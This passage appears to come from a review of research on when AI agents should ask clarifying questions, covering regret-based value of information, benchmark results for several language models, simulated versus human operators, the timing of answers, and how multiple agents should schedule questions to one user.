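For each hidden fact, a solver computes the regret of not knowing it, which is the smallest worst-case loss that any plan can achieve when the fact may or may not hold. A plan's loss is 0 if it is optimal and 1 if nobody could carry it out. This is minimax regret applied to one unknown fact, which makes it a worst-case relative of EVOI. A plan's average loss can't exceed its worst loss, so the regret is an upper limit on the value of a truthful answer about that fact, however likely the fact is. If the regret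 is zero, the same plan is best whether or not the fact holds, so the EVOI is also zero.

A fact can be bad news even when acting without it causes no regret. In a task about blending candy, a change in the cost of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best blend stays the same, so learning about the change early saves nothing.

The regret also depends on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's deadline has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. For a 25-minute limit on rides in the same task, the regret rises from 0 to 0.141. For two large tasks, the solver couldn't prove which plan was best, so the benchmark gives a range for each regret.

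Four language models attempted all the tasks with a simulated operator:

| Language model | Questions per task | First plans that nobody could carry out | Relevant facts learned before the first plan | Twins learned before the first plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

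When Tang and colleagues supplied every fact in advance, only 5 to 28 per cent of the plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three models weakly favoured relevant facts, learning 39 to 52 per cent of them and 32 to 41 per cent of their irrelevant twins. This preference disappeared on the 17 large tasks with exact regrets, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37 per cent of the relevant facts and 39 per cent of the twins.

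The agents could revise a rejected plan twice, which hid much of the difference in how they asked questions. Average losses for GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranged from 0.60 to 0.82 on their first plans, but from 0.42 to 0.45 on their last. Tang and colleagues therefore use the first plan to judge how well an agent asks questions. They didn't test an agent that ranks its questions by value, though they suggest using the solver to build one.

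Other studies found similar waste. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), seven language models could test a source of information before relying on it. They chose 108 unnecessary tests, 61 of which had no expected benefit even before subtracting the cost of testing. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that asking more questions about software tasks did not consistently raise the success rate. As the number of questions grew, users could answer a smaller share of them.

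The program that runs the language model also matters. *AM-Bench* (2026), which removed information from 48 agent tasks, found that the same change to this program could help one language model and harm another. So a result for one agent may not hold for another built on the same language model.

### Simulated users and real ones

In most of these experiments, a language model played the user, but real people answer differently. Tang and colleagues had 19 people act as operators in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planning agent. After a wrong plan, 43 per cent of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 per cent of an ordinary simulated operator's replies. People often said only that the plan was wrong.

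| Operator | Unworkable first plans | Unworkable final plans |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary simulated operator | 48.5% | 6.1% |

The first plan looked harder with the simulated operator than it was with people, and recovery looked slightly easier. Tang and colleagues then adjusted a simulator to match the human replies and used it to compare the four language models. The adjusted simulator left out the correcting fact 48 per cent of the time. The participants weren't experts in the tasks and relied on notes, so experienced dispatchers might answer differently.

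Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also checked their simulated user against people. Its judgments of whether an answer was satisfactory matched people's in 72 of 89 cases, but people rejected only 8 of the 18 answers it rejected. Too many rejections would make corrections look more common than they are. In another test, the simulated user gave replies such as "I don't remember exactly" a fifth of the time, which REVOIR did not account for. REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when those answers were final.

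A question can also change how people treat the result. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who had answered clarifying questions spent less time reviewing the response and were more willing to use it unchanged. They were also more likely to leave in a mistake if the system had asked about that part of the task. This violates the condition that asking changes only what the agent knows. An agent that relies on its user to catch errors should expect fewer corrections after asking a question, and a simulated user with fixed habits wouldn't show this effect.

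### When the question comes too late

An answer is worth less if it arrives after the agent has committed to a course of action. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in long tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed a piece of information from the instructions and supplied it after the agent had completed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the usual number of actions. The agent couldn't ask for it, so the results show the value of the information, not the agent's skill at asking.

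The experiments used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on one of them. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means what the agent should produce, and "input" means which data it should use.

| When the information arrived | Goal, tool use | Input, tool use | Goal, code repair | Input, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
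| In the instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In the tool-use tasks, information about the goal lost most of its value between 10 and 30 per cent of the way through. Information about the input lost value more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of it by exploring. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent that receives information after the midpoint is worse off than if it had never asked. Some of the tool-use results fit this conclusion, but in code repair even very late information helped. On the third benchmark, a set of office tasks, timing made little difference, partly because the agents rarely succeeded even with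 full instructions. Each column rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and language model, so small differences between rows mean little.

Three of the language models could also ask whenever they liked in 300 sessions of office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude succeeded in 11 per cent of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3 per cent. Claude may have asked better questions, or it may just have been better at the tasks.

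### Several agents with one user

An EVOI calculation for one agent treats the demand on the user's attention as fixed. But when a person supervises several agents, each question may delay the answer to another. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), Wang, Liu and Wang study agents that can search for missing information, ask for it, or continue with other work. They prove that scoring each agent's question separately can't always give the best order, because which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting.

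Searching before asking can spare the user an interruption, but each failure makes another search less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the answer is in the user's old emails, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 0.30 chance of success. After one failure, the next search's chance drops to 0.21, and after two, to 0.14. At some point the agent should ask, and it may do better to ask sooner if it has other work to do while it waits.

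The work needed to find the exact solution grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues instead solve the problem for each task and each pair of tasks, and use the results to estimate how much the tasks delay one another. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible cost on average. It reduced costs by 18 to 31 per cent compared with three common rules for when to ask. The calculation assumes that the user always answers correctly and that the agents know how likely each search is to succeed.
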